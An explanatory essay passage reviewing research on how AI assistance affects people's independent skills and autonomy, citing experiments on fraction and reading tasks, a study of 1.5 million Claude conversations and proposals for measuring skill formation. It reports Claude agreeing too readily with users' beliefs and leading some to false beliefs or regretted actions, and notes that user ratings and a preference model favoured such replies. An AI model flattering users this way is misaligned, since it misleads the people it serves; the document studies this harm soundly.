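Some people who use AI lose practice as the baker did. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions. Some could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the control group worked without it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

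| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with access to GPT-5 could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

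How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the test at the start. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in the task.

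These results show the short-term effect of using an assistant for 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again the next day. The assistant was also unusually easy to exploit, since in the fraction experiments it already had the solution to every problem. The control group had just practised on about a dozen similar fraction problems, so part of the gap reflects practice the AI group missed rather than skills it lost. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist once the sidebar was gone. Liu and colleagues cite longer studies that point the same way, including one by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to act more like a tutor reduced the harm.

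People can lose a skill without losing control over their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They say an interaction disempowers someone if it gives her false beliefs, or leads her to judgements or actions that don't fit her own values. Liu and colleagues argue that pupils need fractions to learn algebra, so fractions may be a harder skill to give up than navigating by the stars.

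Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by their risk of disempowering the user. They found a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. In most of these, Claude had agreed too readily with what the person already believed. The risk of any kind of disempowerment was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

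Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that conflicted with their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. But the classifiers made mistakes, and the researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow what happened to people afterwards.

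### What speed and approval leave out

Measuring speedup is a counterfactual test of the kind Sarah Wu and colleagues describe, but the measurement usually stops when the task ends. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people solved more problems than the control group while they had GPT-5. An evaluation that covered only that period would have counted the assistant as a clear success.

An assistant can even score higher by this formula if it makes people less capable. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes for a task alone and 30 with an assistant, a speedup of 100%. If a year of relying on the assistant slows her unaided work to 90 minutes, the speedup rises to 200%, although she still needs 30 minutes with the assistant. To avoid this, an evaluation has to keep her original unaided time as the baseline and report any change in her unaided time separately.

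User approval has a different weakness, since it can reveal only the harms that a user recognises by the time she gives the rating. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which people had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average when people had acted against their own values, presumably because many of them noticed and regretted it.

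This matters for training as well as evaluation, because developers often use models of human preferences to decide which replies to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained by Anthropic to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

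Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that the usage data companies already collect show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they are getting better at doing them alone. Fan proposes linking these data, with users' consent, to independent tests of skill, and randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own work. The tests would need to cover skills that people want to keep. A tourist who uses an assistant to translate menus may not want to learn the language, so a low score in it would not count against the assistant.
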